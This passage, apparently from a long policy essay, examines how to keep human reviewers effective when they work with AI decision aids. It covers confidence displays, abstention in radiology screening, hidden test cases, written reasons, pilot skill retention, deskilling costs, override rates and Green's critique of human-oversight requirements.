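Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among people who do not enjoy thinking hard, who may need the help most. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest. People relied on wrong answers less with partial explanations than with none, but full explanations worked better. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar, where a full answer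 is fairly easy to check.

A 30-second wait before each of 100 scans would take 50 minutes of a radiologist's shift. People also tend to dislike the designs that protect them best, so a hospital that chose software by user satisfaction might reject the safest version.

### Showing uncertainty and passing cases on

Software can help people decide where to focus their attention by showing its confidence level. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) presents a display designed for this purpose by the team that earlier ran the Pakistani trial of AI-trained physicians. The display shows physicians the model's usual accuracy, then uses a colour to show its confidence in each case.

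The colours are useful only if they track accuracy. Suppose a model is wrong in ten of 100 cases and marks 20 cases red for low confidence. If eight of the ten errors are among the red cases, a doctor can find most of the errors by checking only those 20 cases. If the colours are unrelated to accuracy, the red cases will contain about two errors, and the doctor will be falsely reassured about the other eight because they are marked green. Greengrass warns that a confidence display can falsely reassure users in this way when it does not account for missing data or the model's limitations.

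An abstaining system goes further by giving no answer when it is unsure and passing the case to a human. The German software divides the work similarly. It tagged 56.7% of all examinations as normal, and radiologists using it could see these tags before reading. They spent a mean of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 seconds on the rest.

Applied to the radiologist's 100 scans, with 57 tagged as normal, the different ways of working compare as follows.

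| Way of working | Time for 100 scans |
|---|---|
| Full reading of every scan | 112 minutes |
| Own judgement first, then the software's answer on every scan | 137 minutes |
| Own judgement first, with an alert only after a clear disagreement | 113 minutes |
| Faster reading of the 57 scans tagged as normal | 85 minutes |
| No human reading of the 57 tagged scans | 48 minutes |

The savings may be smaller in practice, because the tagged scans are probably easier and might take less than 67 seconds even without a tag. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times without the software. How the hospital uses the saved time also matters. Each of the other 43 scans could get 156 seconds if the radiologist skipped the tagged scans and kept the full shift, but none would get more attention if managers filled the time with more scans.

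Radiologists using the software found only 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or one for every 84 hours of estimated reading time. They recalled about 95 women for further tests for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than in standard screening, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read every examination.

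This is a strong argument for letting software clear some scans, but its tags may have caused radiologists to miss cancers. Radiologists working without the software found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that it would have tagged, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 for radiologists who could see the tags. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomised, but the difference is consistent with automation bias.

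Abstention also does not prevent errors that the software makes with high confidence. A second, human reader can catch some of these, but only if the human does not make the same mistake, as *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* observes about photographs of the eye. Hospitals should therefore look for software that makes few errors and whose errors differ from those of their staff.

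### Hidden test cases

Airports have another way to keep people alert when real threats are rare. Software inserts images of weapons or bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. When a screener responds to one of these images or lets the bag pass, the system reveals that the threat was artificial. Screeners get practice and feedback, and their employer learns how many threats they miss.

The method addresses a problem that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated in a 2005 laboratory experiment. Volunteers searching images for objects missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A radiologist who relies on good software is in a similar position, because the software rarely makes errors. If it misses a cancer in one of every 1,000 scans, the radiologist will encounter such a miss about once every ten shifts.

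A hospital could add two old scans to each radiologist's shift, both showing cancers that the software had missed. Reading them would take just over two minutes, at 67 seconds each. After 50 shifts, the hospital would have 100 results for each radiologist, enough to estimate to within about ten percentage points the share of these cancers they catch. That would be precise enough to distinguish a radiologist who catches 71%, as NHS readers did unaided in Taib and colleagues' experiment, from one who catches 39%, as they did with AI.

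The hospital would need to keep the test scans out of real patients' records, so that nobody received a letter about a cancer they did not have. Radiologists who grew used to finding more cancers might recall more healthy women, and they might learn to recognise the test scans. Airports have shown that the method is practical for baggage, but a hospital would have to test whether it reduces missed cancers.

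### Written reasons

Written reasons are meant to keep doctors from agreeing with a system without thinking. Sánchez reports that the barrister Daniel Sokol advises doctors to have a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, beyond the fact that the system made it, and to record that reason. For example, a radiologist might write that an area the system marked had looked the same for five years.

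Such records would help interpret how often people overrule software. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient deaths did not change.

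The radiologists may have learned that the software was reliable, or they may have stopped checking its output as their workload grew. Written reasons would help show which happened, although a tired radiologist can paste the same sentence into every report.

Giving reasons for 100 decisions would take a doctor 33 minutes at 20 seconds each. A hospital could save time by requiring reasons for every rejection of the AI's advice but only for a random sample of acceptances. If it required them only for rejections, agreeing would always be quicker than disagreeing, which would encourage doctors to accept advice without scrutiny.

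### Limits on what machines decide

Some writers would limit what people delegate to machines rather than try to keep people attentive. The philosopher Scott Robbins argues that machines should only describe and should leave evaluation to people. On this view, software may report a 9 mm mass on a scan but should not rank patients by who deserves treatment first. People can check the reported size against the tissue, but they have no measurement that would settle such a ranking.

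The label "high risk" is a hard case because it looks like a description. *Doubt or punish*, by Carboni, Wehrens and colleagues, examines a trial in two Dutch psychiatric clinics of software that predicts violence by patients. Staff in such clinics sometimes isolate or sedate a patient in response to the risk of violence.

Suppose the software estimates a 15% chance that a patient will attack somebody. Let V be the harm that isolation would prevent if the patient were going to attack, and H the harm of isolating a patient who would have stayed calm. Isolation does more good than harm if the chance of an attack is above

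H / (H + V)

The threshold is 20% if V is four times H and 10% if V is nine times H, so this patient's estimated risk of 15% is below the first threshold and above the second. A programmer who sets the threshold for "high risk" has therefore made a moral judgement, even if the estimate is accurate. Robbins's rule would have the software report 15% and leave the clinic to choose the threshold.

This is an improvement, but the number still depends on value judgements, such as whether throwing a chair counts as violence. Sánchez describes an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their health costs, using cost as a measure of illness. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm passed over many Black patients. In a simulation, using a direct measure of illness raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected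 from 17.7% to 46.5%. The original output was descriptive and predicted cost accurately, but cost was a poor measure of illness.

A descriptive output can also determine the outcome of a case if everyone acts on it, as German banks did with SCHUFA's credit scores. The distinction between description and evaluation helps to find value judgements hidden in software, but it is not enough to show which tasks are safe to delegate.

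*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests considering other features, including how easily people can verify the result, whether they can undo the action, and how far success is a matter of preference. Predictions of violence are hard to verify, because if staff isolate a patient and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong. Considering these features also reveals a danger that Robbins's rule could miss. "No sign of cancer" is a description, but if it is wrong, the harm of a late diagnosis may be irreversible.

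Lehle and Kaesmayr propose "non-delegable junctures", steps that a human must carry out no matter how capable AI becomes. They identify three in qualitative content analysis, a research method for sorting material such as interviews into categories. Humans must choose the background concepts, decide which categories to use, and test those categories in discussion with other people. AI may suggest categories and apply the final ones, but the software will not move past a juncture until a person has completed it.

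Lehle and Kaesmayr argue that human judgement sets the standard for good work at these stages, so a more capable machine would not remove the need for it. This will not persuade someone who thinks that only the quality of the categories matters. They also say that their design does not depend on an operator's vigilance. This is only partly true, because the software can stop until someone approves a list of categories but cannot make that person read it. They have not tested how the design affects people's work, and they acknowledge that other fields would have to identify their own junctures.

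In the psychiatric clinic, choosing the threshold for isolation would be a good candidate. Staff could set it perhaps once a year, after hearing from patients and looking at what happened under the old threshold. Giving one decision a year that kind of attention is much easier than giving it to every scan in a shift of 100.

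## Safeguards for skills and organisations

Asking radiologists for an independent judgement achieves little if they can no longer read a scan well alone, or if their hospital punishes disagreement. Skills and working conditions change over months and years, so protecting them takes regular practice, tests and management decisions. The Italian committee used aviation as its model for this.

### What regulators ask of pilots

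US federal regulations require airlines to have their pilots practise flying by hand in an advanced simulator at least every 24 months (eCFR). The pilots must fly a departure and an arrival manually, recover from a stall, and keep control when the airspeed readings become unreliable, the problem the pilots of Air France Flight 447 faced.

Airlines must also test their pilots. According to LegalFix's copy of *§ 121.441*, a captain must have passed a proficiency check in the past 12 months, and either a check or an approved simulator course in the past six months. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the examiners, according to its *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024). According to the eCFR, examiners may give extra training during the check, but pilots who still fail cannot fly for the airline until they pass. Airlines must also identify pilots who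 do badly, retrain them and track their progress.

For ordinary flights, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends, but does not require, that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and potentially an entire flight. The captain should decide when weather, traffic and the crew's condition make this sensible. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them.

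The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), it encourages manual practice on real flights "when feasible" and asks airlines to check their flight data for any loss of precision. Some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. So even aviation has no agreed amount of manual practice that hospitals could copy.

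### Which skills pilots lose

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, although only two ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that shows pilots how to steer.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 avoided every significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. The researchers also introduced an altimeter fault and disabled the automatic warnings. All 16 pilots noticed something was wrong, but the five who did not check the other altimeters all strayed from their assigned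 altitude.

Navigation errors were more common among pilots whose thoughts wandered more often. Casner and colleagues suggest that people may keep skills like navigation by actively following what the automation does. However, they tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about manual control. In it, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The two studies may be compatible, because Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as being more than 300 feet off the assigned altitude, whereas *Flying the Needles* measured how precisely pilots followed the approach.

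If medicine is similar, an endoscopist might keep the ability to steer the camera for longer than the ability to identify an unusual growth. A long career would also be a poor substitute for recent practice, and hospitals could not rely on doctors to notice that their own skills had declined. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study of 30 airline pilots who believed they were still highly skilled. Without automation, they flew all five test manoeuvres below the standard for a US airline pilot's licence.

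Practice does not always help. Some of Casner's pilots had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in airline training, but they dealt with the faults no better than the others. The researchers think airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. The FAA recommends unexpected exercises because pilots can learn to perform a familiar exercise without being able to cope with anything else.

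### Where the comparison breaks down

A simulator can present every pilot with the same engine failure, and examiners largely agree on what a good response is. Recorded scans and endoscopy simulators allow similar tests of narrow medical tasks. A conversation with a patient is much harder to simulate. Two good judges might pass different sentences in the same case, so an examiner would struggle to mark either wrong.

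Pilots also get faster feedback. They can see at once that they have drifted off course, whereas an endoscopist may not learn of a missed growth for years, if ever. A judge who wrongly keeps a defendant in jail before trial will not find out that the defendant would have stayed out of trouble.

An airline can schedule manual flying for calm weather, with a second pilot watching, so passengers lose little. But when a doctor works without AI to maintain their skills, the patient may miss out on a better diagnosis.

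### Practice without AI and its cost to patients

In *Deskilling dilemma*, El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) propose that hospitals schedule practice sessions without digital aids. They accept that this brings some inefficiency and risk, which they regard as part of learning. They support the proposal with a web article rather than a trial, and acknowledge that systematic evidence on deskilling in healthcare is limited.

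Results from two randomised trials of polyp-detection software, which Sánchez describes, allow a rough estimate of the cost. In one, with 685 patients, the software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. In the other, with 1,058 patients, it raised the rate from 20.3% to 29.1%. Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 colonoscopies a year and switches the software off for 10% of them. The number of patients whose adenomas its endoscopists would miss as a result is

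100 × 0.144 ≈ 14, or 100 × 0.088 ≈ 9

depending on the trial. This may overstate the harm, because the extra adenomas in the first trial were mostly small, and neither trial measured cancers or deaths.

Practice could repay this cost by making endoscopists better in the other 900 examinations. If s is the share of examinations without AI, g the gain from AI, and b the improvement that practice brings to examinations with AI, the hospital finds more adenomas overall when

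b > s × g / (1 − s)

With s at 10%, b must be more than 1.6 percentage points on the first trial's figures, or 1.0 on the second's. The colonoscopy studies in Poland, Japan and Norway did not measure b. Experienced endoscopists in the Norwegian study lost little or no unassisted skill, which suggests that b could be small for them. Practice would still be useful in case the software breaks down for a long time or misses a kind of growth.

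Hospitals can reduce the risk to patients by having doctors practise on recorded cases. Radiologists can also read a real scan alone before they see the software's answer, so they get practice and the patient still benefits from the software. This is harder in colonoscopy, where a second look with the software on would prolong the examination. If doctors withhold a useful aid in order to practise, patients should know and be able to refuse.

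### Tests of unassisted performance

A hospital could use unassisted examinations to check each endoscopist's skill, but this would be very slow. An endoscopist might perform 300 colonoscopies a year, 30 of them without software, and find adenomas in about 28% of those 30. To estimate that rate to within six percentage points, the size of the fall in the Polish study, the hospital would need about 215 unassisted examinations, which would take more than seven years.

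Testing everyone on a standard set of recorded cases would give an answer much sooner and keep the difficulty the same for all. Britain's NHS breast screening programme already has such a scheme, called PERFORMS, in which readers judge sets of 60 challenging mammograms with known answers and then see how they compare with their colleagues. An endoscopy version could use videos, though it would not test how well someone moves the camera.

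People may try harder in a test than in everyday work, so a good score would show their ability but not their usual effort. Test cases hidden among real ones, like those airports use, would give better evidence of effort.

Hospitals would also have to decide what happens to doctors who fail the tests. Suspending them, as airlines ground pilots who fail theirs, makes sense if they may have to take over when the software stops working. If they get excellent results with the software and a colleague could cover for a breakdown, retraining would be more proportionate and would give doctors less reason to resist the tests.

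### Competence before assistance

Another proposal is that trainees should show they can do a task alone before they use AI for it. Casner and colleagues' findings give this some indirect support. The pilots they studied had learned manual flying thoroughly before they relied on automation, and the researchers warn that the skills may not last as well in pilots who never mastered them.

Barkun and colleagues suggest a less strict version, in which early-career endoscopists practise detection with and without software so they learn when to rely on it. They base this on their 13 interviews and have not tested it.

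The learning experiments mostly compared people with and without AI, so they do not show whether it is better to learn unaided first. They do suggest that the kind of help matters. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students different forms of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Another version, which gave hints that teachers had helped design and did not simply reveal the answer, improved practice results even more and largely avoided the later harm.

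A medical school could therefore start with software that comments on a student's own attempt, and allow full assistance after the student passes an unaided test. But delaying full assistance could disadvantage patients. In the Norwegian trial, the endoscopists who found more polyps with the software were the less experienced ones, so their patients would lose most if the software were withheld. As a compromise, the supervisor could watch a second screen with the software on and step in if the trainee misses something.

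El Tarhouny and Farghaly would also change how medical schools assess students. Exams would require students to work out a diagnosis as well as recognise the right one, and students who used AI would explain how it had influenced their reasoning. One obstacle is that trainees often know more about the technology than their teachers do.

The Italian Committee for Bioethics wanted interdisciplinary commissions to keep revising health courses, and wanted engineers to study ethics. These changes could improve doctors' understanding of AI and engineers' understanding of medicine. But like the EU AI Act's AI literacy duty, they would not maintain doctors' ability to diagnose without AI.

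### What override rates can reveal

Organisations can easily count how often staff overrule a system, but the count is hard to interpret. In an invented example, two reviewers each check 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 50 of which are wrong.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 10 | 45 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
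| Wrong decisions at the end | 20 | 90 |

Both reviewers have the same override rate, but the careful one removes more than half of the errors while the careless one nearly doubles them. A very low rate can mean that the software is excellent or that staff approve its output without reading it. A high rate can result from alert staff, poor software or overconfidence.

To tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, the organisation must check whether each reviewer's decisions were right, including those that agreed with the AI. An audit of overruled recommendations alone would miss the errors that a reviewer accepted. If an independent expert examined 200 accepted recommendations from each reviewer, they would expect to find about two errors for the careful reviewer and nine for the careless one.

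Barkun and colleagues recommend tracking how doctors use detection software over time, because declining use may be a sign of lost trust, and excessive reliance a sign of automation bias. If doctors began overriding the software far less often just after managers raised their caseload, the hospital would have good reason to investigate.

### Time, protection and the power to switch off

Disagreeing with a system usually takes longer than agreeing with it. Suppose a caseworker needs one minute to approve a correct recommendation and seven to overrule a wrong one, and the software gets one case in six wrong. In a batch of 60 cases, approving 50 recommendations and overruling 10 takes 120 minutes. If managers raise the batch to 78 cases without allowing more time, proper review would take 156 minutes, because there would be 65 recommendations to approve and 13 to overrule. The caseworker could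 make up the 36-minute shortfall by approving six of the 13 wrong recommendations. Caseload limits should therefore allow enough time to overrule wrong recommendations as well as approve correct ones.

Aviation limits working hours for a similar reason. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, US airlines generally cannot schedule dispatchers, who help plan and follow flights from the ground, for more than ten hours of duty in a row. Limiting hours alone would not be enough in a hospital, because managers could still assign more cases per hour.

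Staff who overrule a system in good faith also need protection from punishment, even if they turn out to be wrong. Monitoring can undermine that protection. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, an article in the aviation training press, attributes the decline of manual flying partly to pilots' fear that flight-data monitoring will flag them. Doctors might similarly stop overruling software if managers used override rates to discipline them. A hospital could reduce this risk by using individual results for training and reserving discipline for recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

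Somebody must also have the authority to suspend the system for everyone. A doctor who rejects one bad sepsis alert does not protect patients on other wards. The hospital should name the person who can switch the system off and decide in advance what evidence would justify doing so, such as a sudden rise in missed cases after an update.

This authority means little if the hospital can't manage without the software. In the Swedish screening trial, AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If a hospital cut its reading staff by the same proportion and later returned to standard screening, the remaining radiologists would have to do nearly 80% more reading. The hospital would be under pressure to keep using a system it no longer trusted, unless it had spare staff or an agreement with another hospital.

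### Policies adopted in 2025 and 2026

Recent policies pay more attention to checking AI's output than to preserving the skills needed to check it. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance. It asked hospitals to set up oversight of AI tools, monitor them after installation, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. Such monitoring could reveal a failing system, but the guidance's main elements did not include regular tests of how well doctors perform without AI.

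*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) sets out the position of the European Society for Organ Transplantation. The society wants AI to augment human expertise rather than replace it, and considers better AI literacy essential. It also calls for clearer ways to monitor systems after approval, because their performance can drift. These aims are reasonable, but a transplant unit would still have to work out how to maintain its surgeons' judgement in practice.

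California required courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy on its use by December 2025. Under these policies, staff, and judges when they are not deciding cases, must take reasonable steps to check that AI-generated material is accurate. In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in India, went further and prohibited the district courts from using AI to reach findings or judgments. It also told them to record how they used AI and how people verified the results. The prohibition should help to preserve judges' skills, because they still have to do the central part of the work themselves, but it also rules out any improvement that AI could bring to those decisions.

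### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green argues that requiring humans to check an algorithm can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies make it easier to justify using flawed algorithms. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the human who has the final say, and when something goes wrong, it can blame that person instead of its own decision to buy the system.

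Green proposes that institutions should have to justify a system before they use it. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would need evidence that this oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could not use the system without democratic approval.

For example, a job centre that wanted to sort unemployed people by algorithm would have to justify sorting them and test whether clerks with a normal caseload could spot the algorithm's mistakes. Poland's job centres might have failed such a test before their system affected anyone.

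Green's claim about human ability is too general. People improved on AI's answers in some experiments, such as the one on classifying birds, and radiologists worked well with AI in the Swedish trial. But this variation in results supports Green's proposal, because an institution cannot know whether oversight will work for a particular system and staff without testing it.

The main objections are cost and delay. A small agency may be unable to afford a trial of every system, and people may suffer while they wait for a useful one. If the hospital with 1,000 colonoscopies a year postponed its detection software for six months, its endoscopists would miss adenomas in 44 to 72 more patients, based on the two trials. The proposal could also favour bad existing practices, since caseworkers and judges get their jobs without proof that they decide well unaided.

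These objections are strongest when the system has already done well in trials and its errors are easy to reverse, and weaker when it could wrongly cut off someone's benefits. Institutions could lower the cost by sharing evidence, and reduce the delay by first introducing a system in a few randomly chosen departments and comparing them with the others. They would also need to repeat the test every few years, because staff who can catch a system's errors when it is new may lose that ability after relying on it for a long time.
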